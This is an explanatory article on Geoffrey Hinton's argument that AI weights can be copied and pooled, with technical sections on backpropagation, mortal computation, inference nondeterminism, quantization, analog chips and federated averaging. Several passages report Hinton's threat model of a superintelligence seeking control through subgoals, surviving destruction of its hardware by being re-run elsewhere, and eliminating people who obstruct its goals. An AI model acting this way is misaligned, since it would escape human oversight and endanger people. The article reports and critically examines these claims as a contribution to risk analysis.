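# Copying and sharing knowledge between AI systems as a source of risk

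## Hinton's argument and the terms it uses

Everything an AI system such as ChatGPT has learned is stored in a long file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it to a second machine, which will then do what the first one did. Nobody can do this with a human brain. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, has argued since 2023 that this difference lets AI systems gather and share knowledge far faster than people can. He thinks they will probably become much more intelligent than people as a result, and that people may then be unable to control them. Nick Bostrom and Kaj Sotala, who write about the long-term future of AI, had listed copying among the advantages of digital minds years earlier, but Hinton brought the point to a wide public.

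### Weights, gradients and backpropagation

A neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the products and sends a result to the next layer. These connection strengths are called weights, and they hold what the network has learned. Designers choose the network's layout, and a model is that layout with a particular set of weights. A copy is one running instance of a model, with the same weights as every other copy.

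Training starts from random weights and corrects them example by example. Take the smallest possible case, a single connection with weight *w* that turns an input *x* into the output *wx*. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight is currently 1. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the squared error with respect to the weight: 2*x*(*wx* − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that the error falls as the weight rises. Raise the weight by a tenth of 16, to 2.6, and the output becomes 5.2 and the squared error drops to 0.64. The gradient is this same piece of information for every weight in the network at once: which way to move it, and how strongly, to reduce the error on the data at hand. (Mathematicians define the gradient as pointing towards greater error, so in their notation training subtracts it.)

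This is trivial with one weight, but with a trillion weights in many layers it is hard to work out how much a weight near the input contributed to an error that only shows at the output. Backpropagation does it by going through the network in reverse. If two connections in a row have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the output is *y* = *w*₂*w*₁*x*. If the right answer is *t*, the slope for the later weight is 2(*y* − *t*)·*w*₁*x*, and the slope for the earlier weight is 2(*y* − *t*)·*w*₂*x*. Both contain the error term 2(*y* − *t*). The computer calculates that term once, at the output, and multiplies it by *w*₂ to carry it back a layer. Repeating this step for each earlier layer gives the slope for every weight in one backward pass. Hinton gave a non-mathematical example in a December 2022 interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he has a stake. If the network labels a picture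 of a cat "dog", the backward pass adjusts the network so that the next time the label will be "cat".

The formula for the earlier weight contains *w*₂, and much of Hinton's argument depends on that detail. To carry the error back through a connection, the computer needs the exact strength of that connection and, more generally, an exact description of how every unit responded on the way forward. Digital hardware provides this description because it uses a lot of energy to make every component behave as a clean switch. Analog hardware, in which a voltage or a current directly represents a quantity, can run on far less power, but no two analog chips behave quite alike and nobody has a full description of any of them. Hinton told Radical Ventures that backpropagation therefore cannot run on analog hardware.

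Training is also a separate phase from use. When the developer stops training, it saves the weights and puts the model into use, and the weights normally stay fixed after that. Workday, a software company, mentions this freezing in its report on a 2026 event at which Hinton spoke. What a user tells a chatbot is added to the text of the conversation, which the model processes again as it produces each new word. It does not change the weights, and it does not reach other copies of the model unless the developer later trains on that conversation. (Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after the main training without losing earlier knowledge, is a separate research problem.) Hinton's popular statements tend to leave out the distinction between training and use. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes him at a conference in May 2023 as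 saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." That is roughly right for copies that a developer is training together, but wrong for the millions of conversations that a finished chatbot is holding at any moment.

### From cheap hardware to alarm

Hinton came to the argument while trying to get rid of digital computers. He had co-written the 1986 *Nature* paper that made backpropagation famous, but he doubted that the brain could work that way, because a brain watching a stream of images cannot keep stopping to run itself backwards. He presented a substitute, the Forward-Forward algorithm, at the AI research conference NeurIPS, as Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton’s Forward-Forward Algorithm Charts a New Path for Neural Networks* (8 December 2022) reported. The algorithm makes two forward passes, one on real data and one on "negative" data, which the network should learn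 to distinguish from the real data. It has no backward pass, so it needs no exact description of the hardware and might run on cheap analog chips.

The paper behind the talk introduced the term "mortal computation". Kleiner (2024) quotes the key passage in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, a philosophical article that also attempts a formal definition. If learning exploits the quirks of one piece of hardware, the resulting weights are useless on any other, and the computation "dies with the hardware". Conventional computation is immortal in the sense that the same program or weights will run on another machine. Hinton proposed giving up separability, the property that learned software can move to other hardware and still do the same thing. Some researchers still think he was right, including Ororbia and Friston, who argue in *Mortal Computation* (2023) that artificial general intelligence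 may require mortal computation.

In December 2022 Hinton thought mortality was worth its drawbacks. He described to Radical Ventures a toaster with the power of GPT-3, the 2020 language model, that would cost a few dollars, run on a few watts, start out "remarkably stupid" and get smarter with use. But nobody could write the program once and upload it to a billion toasters, because each would have to learn from examples for itself, "like having a billion toddlers". He said in the keynote that computer scientists would hate the idea because it went against one of their founding principles; Benzon (2022) reproduces the remark from a news report.

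A few months later he was drawing the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. In an interview included on a page of collected notes entitled *Geoffrey Hinton*, he traced the change to his research at Google, where he was trying to design analog language models that would use much less power and "began to fully realize the advantage of being digital". He gave a similar account to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in June 2026, in a passage that appears in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*. He said he had always believed that AI would get smarter by becoming more like the brain, and then saw that digital systems had something "much better than our brains".

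Brown reports that in May 2023 Hinton said models like GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet know a thousand times as much as a person. He had assumed that following a gradient in a computer could never outdo the product of millions of years of evolution. According to the New Statesman, he told a Cambridge audience that he had "suddenly changed" his mind about this a few months before. None of these accounts mentions a new finding about hardware. Hinton had earlier treated the need for each brain-like machine to learn everything for itself as a drawback to accept in exchange for inexpensive devices, such as a cheap toaster. He now saw the same limitation as the reason people would fall behind.

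Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely, and his argument reached the public within days. Taylor (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*, quotes the image he gave the BBC of 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them has learned. He is more careful in his lecture abstracts than in his interviews, and the abstracts show how his argument grew. The abstract for his Cambridge lecture on 25 May, preserved in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), moves from separability through mortal computation to digital copies that look at different data and average their weight changes. It ends with his belief that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us", but does not mention losing control.

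Hinton takes that step in the abstract for a lecture at MIT, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* He keeps most of the Cambridge wording but adds that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people would be unlikely to stop it. He concludes that the most urgent research question is how to make sure it never wants to. He also allows that digital minds ought to be less prone to religion and war, because they are immortal and did not evolve. By the time of the Romanes Lecture in Oxford, in February 2024, he had added a mechanism. In the account by Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, superintelligences compete for resources and the most aggressive ones win.

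The copying argument has changed little since then. The abstract of a June 2025 lecture, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, names immortality and the sharing of what copies have learned as "two huge advantages" of digital systems over people. In recent interviews, though, Hinton relies on this argument less and talks more about the goals AI systems will have. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he called for AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. In an interview with Channel 4 News, according to a Bulgarian report, 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, he warned that a superintelligence that came to treat people as an obstacle to its goals could easily get rid of them.

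### The argument in five premises

Hinton does not number his steps, and he seldom gives all of them in one place. The MIT abstract comes closest. Laid out in order, the argument has five premises:

1. Learned software is separable from hardware, so anyone who has a model's weights can copy the model exactly.
2. Copies of a model can learn different things and then pool them cheaply.
3. People can do neither of these things and have to teach one another through language.
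4. Digital systems will therefore come to know and do much more than people.
5. People would find such systems hard to control.

The claims that AI systems can be copied exactly and can pool knowledge easily are about engineering, and engineers can check them on existing machines. The claim about people is about biology and psychology, and it also concerns the present. Hinton argues that a connection strength in a brain means nothing apart from the rest of that brain. He told Radical Ventures that one person's weights "wouldn't work at all" in another person's head, and that uploading a person's knowledge would require the whole pattern of connections, the time delays along them, the behaviour of every neuron and even the chemicals in its local blood supply.

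Hinton's prediction that digital systems will far surpass people includes a claim about the present, that chatbots already know thousands of times more than any one person. None of the abstracts explains how he arrived at that figure, and "know" here can only mean that the model gives right answers over an enormous range of subjects. The prediction also covers what AI will be able to do, and Hinton is open about it being a guess. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, quotes him as saying that AI will get much more intelligent than people and then adding "that's my guess".

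The forecast rests on more than copying, despite what the word "therefore" suggests. In the abstracts Hinton also relies on backpropagation, which he thinks works much better at large scale than any learning procedure for analog hardware. In 2026, as Lichtenberg reports, he proposed that a language model could also learn without new data by reasoning from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and using the contradiction as a training signal. If that works, AI could overtake people even if pooling knowledge helped only a little. A more awkward possibility for Hinton is that machines could share knowledge perfectly and still be poor at using it.

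Loss of control is also a forecast, and a conditional one, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. It also requires a reason why a very knowledgeable system would act against people, which copying and pooling do not supply. Hinton's reason is that a system able to set its own intermediate goals, or subgoals, will find that gaining more control makes its other goals easier to reach. He made this argument at the conference that Brown covered. Only one of his remarks there links the engineering directly to the danger. He said that a digital intelligence can survive the loss of its hardware, since someone can run it again on any machine that follows the same instructions. If so, destroying the hardware would not reliably stop it.

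Hinton's estimates for this last forecast vary. Lichtenberg reports his estimate as a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a report on one of his talks, gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in October 2026 that the percentage was not based on any research. Hinton replied, according to the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika, that nobody would board a bus that had a 10 percent chance of crashing. He said the number is meant to convey that the risk is serious, and that how serious it is may be unknown. Hinton fairly describes how people use such figures, but he also concedes Huang's point that the number is not a measurement.

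Some of the fiercest objections to Hinton address none of the five premises. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of language models, replied to him in 2026 that researchers are creating "interactive fiction", not new beings. Hinton does believe that today's chatbots are conscious, and Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency disappears if he is wrong about what kind of thing they are, but this does not seem to follow. Weights can be copied just as exactly whether or not anything has experiences when the model runs, and a system without experiences could still be very capable and hard to stop.

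### Three kinds of transfer

A statement such as "AI systems can share what they know instantly" can refer to three different operations, and Hinton does not clearly distinguish them when he presents his argument to general audiences.

One way to share knowledge between AI systems is to copy a whole model. Someone sends the file of weights to another machine, which then does everything the original did. No learning takes place. The copy replaces whatever model the receiving machine was running before, so copying cannot combine what two models have learned separately.

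Pooling combines what different copies learn, within limits. Suppose *n* copies start from the same weights *W*, and each trains on its own data and arrives at its own set of changes, Δ₁ to Δₙ. All of them then adopt the weights *W* + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/*n*. Hinton's 2023 abstracts describe averaging the weight changes and the 2025 Bristol abstract describes averaging the weights, but the two are equivalent when every copy starts from *W*, because averaging *W* + Δ₁ through *W* + Δₙ gives the same formula. The formula also shows why the example of the 10,000 people is imprecise. If only one copy in 10,000 encounters a certain fact, and the others' changes neither help nor hinder, its change enters the average at a ten-thousandth of its original size. The copies end up identical, but they may not know the fact.

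Hinton's figures for the speed of sharing apply to pooling. According to Stellar Moments, a site with unofficial summaries of his lectures, he compared about 100 bits in a spoken sentence with a billion bits that two digital copies exchange when they average their weights, a factor of ten million. In the Kantrowitz interview, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, the model has a trillion connections and the copies exchange something like a trillion bits, which would make the factor ten billion for the same 100-bit sentence. The Bristol abstract gives the figure as "millions of times". The factor therefore grows with the size of the model Hinton has in mind. It also counts bits sent rather than knowledge gained, and a trillion-bit update may only correct a few mistakes.

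The remaining operation is teaching a different model, usually by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another. Hinton's abstracts present this as the weaker method of sharing knowledge, the one an old analog computer would have to use to teach a younger one. It works by "getting the younger computer to mimic the outputs", and he calls education of this sort "a slow and painful process". Two digital models face much the same limitation if they have different layouts or, in general, if their training began from different random weights. A given weight in one has no counterpart in the other, and averaging the two files would normally produce nonsense.

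In a lecture at Queen's University, summarized on Stellar Moments, Hinton asked the audience to imagine a thousand students who each take one course and, by sharing weights as they go, all end up knowing the content of a thousand courses. This works only if the students start with identical brains. Copies of a single model meet that condition, but a model from OpenAI and a model from Google do not. One can learn from the other only through its outputs, as a pupil learns from a teacher, though perhaps much faster.

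## Running and copying one model on different hardware

A short program can check whether two files of weights are identical by reducing each to a fingerprint of a few dozen characters. If the fingerprints match, the files almost certainly match in every bit. Hinton's first premise has to cover behavior as well as files, because his argument works only if the copy does what the original did. That behavior depends on both the weights and the chips and software that run them.

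### What separability requires

Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it consists of operations from some reference list, arranged in a certain order, with the results of some serving as inputs to others. He calls every other computation mortal. For ordinary computers, the reference list is the processor's instruction set, which specifies every operation the processor can perform, such as adding two numbers or moving a value from one place in memory to another. A programmer doesn't need to know how the transistors carry out these operations, and a program written for one processor will run on any other that implements the same instruction set, even if the two differ in speed, size and internal design.

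Taken literally, the formal definition of immortal computation is too broad. It requires only that a suitable reference list exist, and a list whose only entry is the whole computation would qualify. Kleiner's surrounding text adds the condition that a class of hardware implements the list. So whether a computation counts as immortal depends partly on which machines people have built.

Nvidia and Google chips use different instruction sets, so machine instructions for one will not run on the other. The same model can still run on both because its weights are data. Engineers write the surrounding program in a higher-level language (roughly, "multiply these inputs by these weights"), and a compiler translates it into each chip's instructions. Moving a model between chips therefore depends on the compiler as well as the weights file.

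Kleiner reads "mortal" computation in two ways. The epistemic reading rests on the word "unknown" in Hinton's remark about large and unknown variations in how a chip's parts connect. On this reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that no outside programmer knows in full, and better measurement could make it immortal without changing the chip. On the ontic reading, which Kleiner draws from Hinton's remarks about the nonlinearities of individual chips, the computation uses physical properties that no step-by-step program has, so no amount of measurement would turn it into such a program. Kleiner does not choose between the readings, and argues that consciousness, if it is a computation at all, must be a mortal one, because there are presumably conscious animals that nobody can program.

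Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, rejects the distinction between mortal and immortal computation. He argues that software is only a configuration of hardware. Two computers that are physically identical, down to the value of every bit, cannot differ in their software, so there is no separate thing that could outlive one machine and move to another. He compares believing in such a thing to Descartes's belief in a mind distinct from the body, and concludes that immortal computations have never existed.

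He is probably right about what software is, but this barely weakens Hinton's practical claim. When an engineer copies a model, she sets the memory of a second machine to the same pattern of bits as the first, and the second machine then behaves like the first. Hinton's claim depends on this process being easy and reliable, which it can be even if nothing immaterial passes between the machines.

Bennett's more practical point is that a program's performance depends on what interprets it. His example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. Researchers took AIXI to be the upper limit of intelligence until later work showed that this depended on which abstract computer interpreted its programs. Bennett writes the outcome as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the program, *f*₂ the interpreter and *f*₃ the world in which the agent pursues its goals. A claim about how well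 *f*₁ performs is incomplete without *f*₂. For a language model, *f*₁ is the file of weights and *f*₂ is the chips, number formats and serving software. Engineers can test the premise by changing *f*₂ and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes.

### The file and what it leaves out

Hinton's example in the Kantrowitz interview was a model with a trillion weights. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which makes the file 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer it in about 27 minutes. A link ten times as fast takes under three minutes, and a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes just under two days. A model of this size takes the same time to copy even if training it took thousands of processors months.

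Running a copy of a model costs more than making one. A processor with 80 gigabytes of memory holds 40 billion 16-bit weights, so the trillion-weight model in Hinton's example needs 25 processors just to hold its weights. A thousand copies would need 25,000. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), on faults in serving its Claude models, notes in a footnote that these models are too large for one chip and run across "tens of chips or more". The supply of chips therefore limits the number of copies long before the cost of sending files does. But one running copy can handle many conversations at once, so a company needs far fewer copies than it has users.

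The weights are also useless on their own. The receiving machine needs a description of the network's layout, the table that converts text into numbers and back, and a program that carries out the multiplications. These are small and just as easy to copy. But the word "exactly" hides some larger omissions:

- A second machine that receives only the file has no record of the conversation so far, or of any task that the first had half finished.
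- Many chatbots and AI agents keep notes between sessions, such as facts about a user or a record of earlier attempts at a task. They normally sit in a separate database.
- A model that looks things up with a search engine, or runs code to check its sums, will give worse answers on a machine that offers neither.
- Passwords and keys let an agent into other people's systems.

Most of this is digital too, and someone with access could copy it along with the weights. A conversation of a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) comes to about 4 megabytes of English text, a tiny fraction of the size of the weights. Access rights are different, because a copied key works only as long as the system's owner accepts it. A thief who copies only the weights gets everything the model learned in training, but may get none of what a particular copy has found out since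 and none of its permissions.

### Different answers from the same weights

Chatbots normally pick each word partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt differ by design. Developers can switch this off by setting a value called the temperature to zero, which makes the program always take the most probable word, but the answers often differ even then.

The variation comes from rounding. A computer keeps only so many digits of each number, and the order in which it adds numbers affects which digits it loses. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a more extreme example, in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives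 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that the variation comes mainly from other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch rises and falls with traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the chip splits long sums into blocks, and so the order of the additions. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing instead. A graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once, and they supposed that whichever finished first went into the sum first. Thinking Machines argued that this was mostly wrong. According to a passage that Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes on his blog, running a language model usually involves no additions whose order depends on which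 calculation finishes first. Thinking Machines expected the same variation from servers that use ordinary processors or Google's chips.

The effect can be large. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells a code-editing model, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. With replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all the outputs matched. Morph puts the overhead of complete repeatability at about 34 percent, and a company whose customers only want good answers has little reason to accept it.

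A tiny rounding difference can change a whole answer because the model writes one token at a time. When the top two tokens have nearly the same probability, rounding decides which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. The 80 outputs therefore don't show that the model's knowledge differed between runs. The experiment used one set of weights throughout and involved no copying. A copy is exact enough for Hinton's argument if its outputs differ from the original's no more than the original's own outputs differ between quiet and busy hours. Identical arithmetic matters more to researchers who want to repeat an experiment or a training run.

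### Faults in serving Claude

Some variation is more serious than a different choice between two equally likely words. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips: Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. It says it aims to give users answers of the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025 it failed to do so, and it traced users' complaints to three separate faults.

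One of the three faults, which was unrelated to the type of chip, caused Anthropic's system to send some ordinary requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. At the worst hour, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two arose on TPUs. In one of them, a wrong setting on the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so a few people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

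The remaining fault shows how hardware details can affect a model's answers. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token in 16-bit numbers, but the part of the TPU that processes them works natively in 32 bits, and the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precision and sometimes disagreed, which dropped that token from consideration. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had been hiding another bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug appeared or not depending on which operations ran before or after the shortcut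 and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

This is an example of Bennett's *f*₂. The weights had not changed, and Anthropic restored normal service by repairing the software around them, so the episode does not show that Claude's knowledge was tied to one kind of chip. It does show that getting the same program to run properly on another machine can take a lot of work. Anthropic has strict standards for keeping its versions equivalent, yet it needed weeks to find the faults, partly because its tests missed them. The company says one reason for this is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Because of this robustness, copying need not be as exact as the wording of Hinton's premise suggests, but someone who runs a copy on unfamiliar chips may not notice that it is slightly worse.

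### Copies at lower precision

People who cannot afford the hardware for a full copy often run a smaller one. The usual method is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. A 4-bit version allows 16 values per weight and, for the trillion-weight model, takes up about 500 gigabytes. The 10-gigabit link can transfer that in under seven minutes, and the 4-bit version needs only a quarter as many processors as the full copy. But quantization discards information, so someone who has only the 4-bit file cannot recover the original weights.

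*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues at IBM and elsewhere, 2025) reports the average scores of two small language models on nine benchmarks, first with 16-bit weights and then with 4-bit weights produced by an established method called SpinQuant. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell from 70.0 to 67.6 percent, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.2-1B fell from 45.5 to 42.4 percent.

Those results depend on how the serving software sets the range of permitted input values for each layer. SpinQuant rounds each layer's inputs as well as its weights, and in its original form it adjusts that range for every token as the model runs. When Büchel and colleagues instead fixed the ranges in advance, which is easier to implement in hardware, Phi-3-mini's average dropped to 63.3 percent and Llama's to 25.3 percent. On grade-school math problems, Llama went from 45.8 percent at full precision to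 2.1 percent, which makes it useless for that purpose. Judging how well a 4-bit copy of a model works therefore requires knowing how it is run.

Exact copying is still possible because the 16-bit file remains available, but the copies most people can afford to run are often inexact.

### Putting trained models on analog chips

Hinton's contrast between immortal and mortal computation implies that using analog hardware means giving up copying in exchange for low power. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston accept that trade to save energy, though they concede that programs bound to their hardware could be brittle. A conventional computer stores the weights in memory and moves them to the processor for each computation. According to the paper, moving data from off-chip memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing the arithmetic on it. Ororbia and Friston propose computing inside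 the memory instead.

But computing inside the memory does not by itself prevent copying. Soon after Hinton's talk, the pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension (2023) objected in *Hinton*, a LessWrong post, that computing in memory would deliver the benefits Hinton hoped for with or without mortality. Engineers have since been building and simulating such chips, and they load them with weights trained on digital computers.

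In a typical design, each weight is stored as the conductance of one or more memory cells, meaning how easily they let current through. Inputs arrive as voltages. The current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in a column add up automatically, so each column does a neural network's multiplying and adding in a single step. Converters at the edges turn digital inputs into voltages and the output currents back into digital numbers. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) reports that system studies project such chips to be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia A100 processor for models that fit on them.

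The copies on these chips are inexact. A cell never settles at exactly the target conductance, its readings fluctuate, and in some materials the conductance drifts over the following days. The converters add rounding errors. Büchel and colleagues note that the noise also differs from chip to chip.

Engineers first dealt with noisy memory cells by preparing the network in advance. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, trained image classifiers in a special way so that they would lose little accuracy on such cells. Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, put a speech model with 45 million weights on more than 140 million cells without extra training for the hardware. Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration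 of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, then wrote the 7.1 million distinct weights of a small language model into 28.3 million cells. Its average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8 percent below that of the digital reference.

These were real chips, but a trillion-weight model is about 140,000 times as large as the one Chen and colleagues used. The results for larger language models come from simulations. Büchel and colleagues based their simulated noise on measurements of a real 64-core chip, while Karfakis and Gupta simulated a different kind of memory cell, with coarse 6-bit output converters, as it would behave one day after the weights were written.

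| Model | Digital original | Analog, unmodified | Analog, adapted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.5 | 35.7 | 40.9 | Büchel and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | 70.0 | 62.0 | 66.2 | Büchel and colleagues |
| Phi-4 | 74.4 | 27.0 | 72.2 | Karfakis and Gupta |

The scores are average percentages, and the two studies used different sets of tests. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, scores 27 percent when someone writes its weights into the simulated cells without adaptation, which is close to guessing on its multiple-choice tests. With the adaptation, it scores within 2.2 points of the original model.

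The studies adapted their models quite differently. Büchel and colleagues had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text. They then trained a noise-resistant version to imitate the original on that text, adding random errors to the weights and trimming the largest weights as they went. For Phi-3-mini, this took 96 older graphics processors about 230 hours. This training is done once per model rather than once per chip, because it produces another digital file, which anyone can write to as many analog chips as they like.

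Karfakis and Gupta's method requires no training. They noticed that a few unusually large weights cause much of the damage. The chip has to fit the largest weight into its range of conductances, which squeezes the others into a small part of the range where errors matter more. So before writing the weights to the chip, they apply a rotation, a mathematical operation that spreads large values out. For example, a suitable rotation turns four weights of 10, 0, 0 and 0 into four weights of size 5, whose squares also add up to 100. If the errors on each cell are 5 percent of the largest weight, the rotation cuts them from 0.5 to 0.25. A digital step afterwards reverses the rotation, so on perfect hardware the model would calculate exactly what it did before. They also subtract the average input and add its effect back digitally. The procedure adds less than 1 percent to the model's operations.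 It works better on larger models. The two largest they tried came within 4 points of the original with 6-bit and 8-bit converters, while the two smallest language models in the study kept larger gaps.

Multiple-choice tests probably understate what analog noise does to longer answers. In tests by Büchel and colleagues, the unmodified Phi-3-mini lost only 2 points on easy science questions but 21 on math problems that required several steps. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A model that writes one token at a time cannot take a token back, so an error caused by noise becomes context for every later token and leads to more errors. The paper proposes using diffusion language models, which fill in masked text and refine it over several passes. In its simulations, extra passes narrowed the gap between noisy and noise-free performance.

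The math results also measure how much one analog copy differs from another. Büchel and colleagues repeated each test with ten random draws of the noise, as though they had written the same file to the chip ten times. The unmodified Phi-3-mini averaged 58.5 percent on the math problems, with a spread of about 8 points either way. After the noise-resistant training, it averaged 71.4 percent and the spread shrank to about 1 point, even though the hardware was no more precise.

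Noise can also change how a model responds to dangerous requests. The unmodified Phi-3-mini refused 82 percent of harmful prompts in its digital form and 73 percent with simulated analog noise. It also refused fewer harmless prompts, so it seems to have become less cautious overall. Llama-3.2-1B refused slightly more often with noise, but the difference was well within the variation between noise draws. Two small models are too few to establish whether noise generally makes models refuse more or less, but the results show that a copy can keep most of a model's abilities while preserving its safety training less well.

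### Getting knowledge out of an analog chip

All these transfers go from a digital file to an analog chip. They show that analog hardware can take a good copy of a digital model, which is more than Hinton's contrast suggests, but they do not test his claim about mortality. His mortal computer learns on its own hardware from the start, and nobody ever has a file of its weights. To refute him, someone would have to copy the knowledge of a chip that had learned this way to a second chip without teaching the second chip from examples.

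In a blog post, the gears to ascension suggested, without experimental evidence, that a trained model could be copied at least roughly from one chip to another. Engineers could scan the trained chip with the kind of hardware they use to examine ordinary processors, and a learned converter could then adapt the scan to a different chip. The copy would not behave identically, because the original would have come to rely on tiny faults that the scan missed. Training the copy to imitate the original's outputs would reduce the difference.

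Current analog chips make part of it look feasible. Engineers set each cell's conductance by repeatedly writing a value, reading it back and correcting it until it is close to the target, so they can already read the conductances, if imprecisely. On Kleiner's epistemic reading of mortality, this brings the computation much closer to being immortal. But these chips have orderly grids of cells because their designers wanted to load digital models onto them. The cheap hardware that Hinton imagined, with unknown connections and no provision for reading them, would be much harder to scan. And if the ontic reading is right, the readable values are only part of the computation.

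*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes the method closest to learning in place. The method keeps a model's original weights fixed on the analog chip and trains a small set of additional weights to adjust the model to a new task and to the hardware's faults. The training passes errors backwards through noisy analog multiplications, and it improved Llama models of up to 8 billion weights. Hinton's statement that backpropagation cannot run on analog hardware is therefore too strong, at least for modest adjustments to a model already trained on digital computers. The original weights remain as easy to copy, but the additional ones would presumably be less useful on a different chip, to the extent that they compensate for the faults of this one.

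## Pooling what separate copies have learned

Hinton's second premise is that copies of a model can learn different things and then efficiently combine what they have learned. Developers rely on this whenever they train a large model, and the premise is true in that setting. It becomes less reliable the longer the copies train separately before combining their results, and the more their tasks differ.

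### Averaging gradients

Suppose two copies of the network with a single weight *w*, which turns an input *x* into *wx*, both have *w* = 1. One copy gets the input 2 with the right answer 6, and the slope of its squared error is −16, as in the earlier example. The other gets the input 1 with the right answer 5. Its output is 4 too low, so its slope is 2 · 1 · (1 − 5) = −8. The average of the two slopes is −12. A single machine holding both examples would also get a slope of −12 for its average error, because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. Both copies then use this average slope to correct *w*, so they are still identical when the next examples arrive.

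The same holds for any number of copies and weights. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gives the formula for *K* copies. If copy *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* examples and calculates the gradient *g*ₖ on them, the weighted average Σ(*n*ₖ/*n*)*g*ₖ is the gradient on all *n* examples. Engineers call this data-parallel training, and it is the standard way to train a large language model. When Hinton says that whatever one copy learns, all the others know, he is describing how a company trains one model on many processors.

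The equality fails once the copies' weights differ. A slope of −16 is correct at *w* = 1 but can't be used for a copy that has reached *w* = 4. So the copies must exchange gradients after every correction, which takes a very fast network. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates this for Llama 3, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, and estimates that the processors would need a connection of 126.5 gigabits a second to spend even half their time computing.

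Copies that average their gradients also learn only what one machine could have learned from the same data. A thousand copies get through the data faster, but less than a thousand times faster. Their examples are combined into one batch, the set of examples used for a single correction. With a fixed amount of data, larger batches mean fewer corrections, and Charles and colleagues found that ordinary training gets worse quickly as the batch grows past its best size.

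### Training apart and averaging later

McMahan and colleagues at Google wanted to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting the data. Phones often have slow connections, so exchanging gradients after every step would take far too long. In their method, federated averaging, a server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains on its own data for many steps and sends back the updated weights, which the server averages, counting phones with more examples more heavily. This cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100. The examples never leave the phone, but an update can still reveal something about them. For example, in a simple model with one input per word, the changed weights show exactly which words the user typed.

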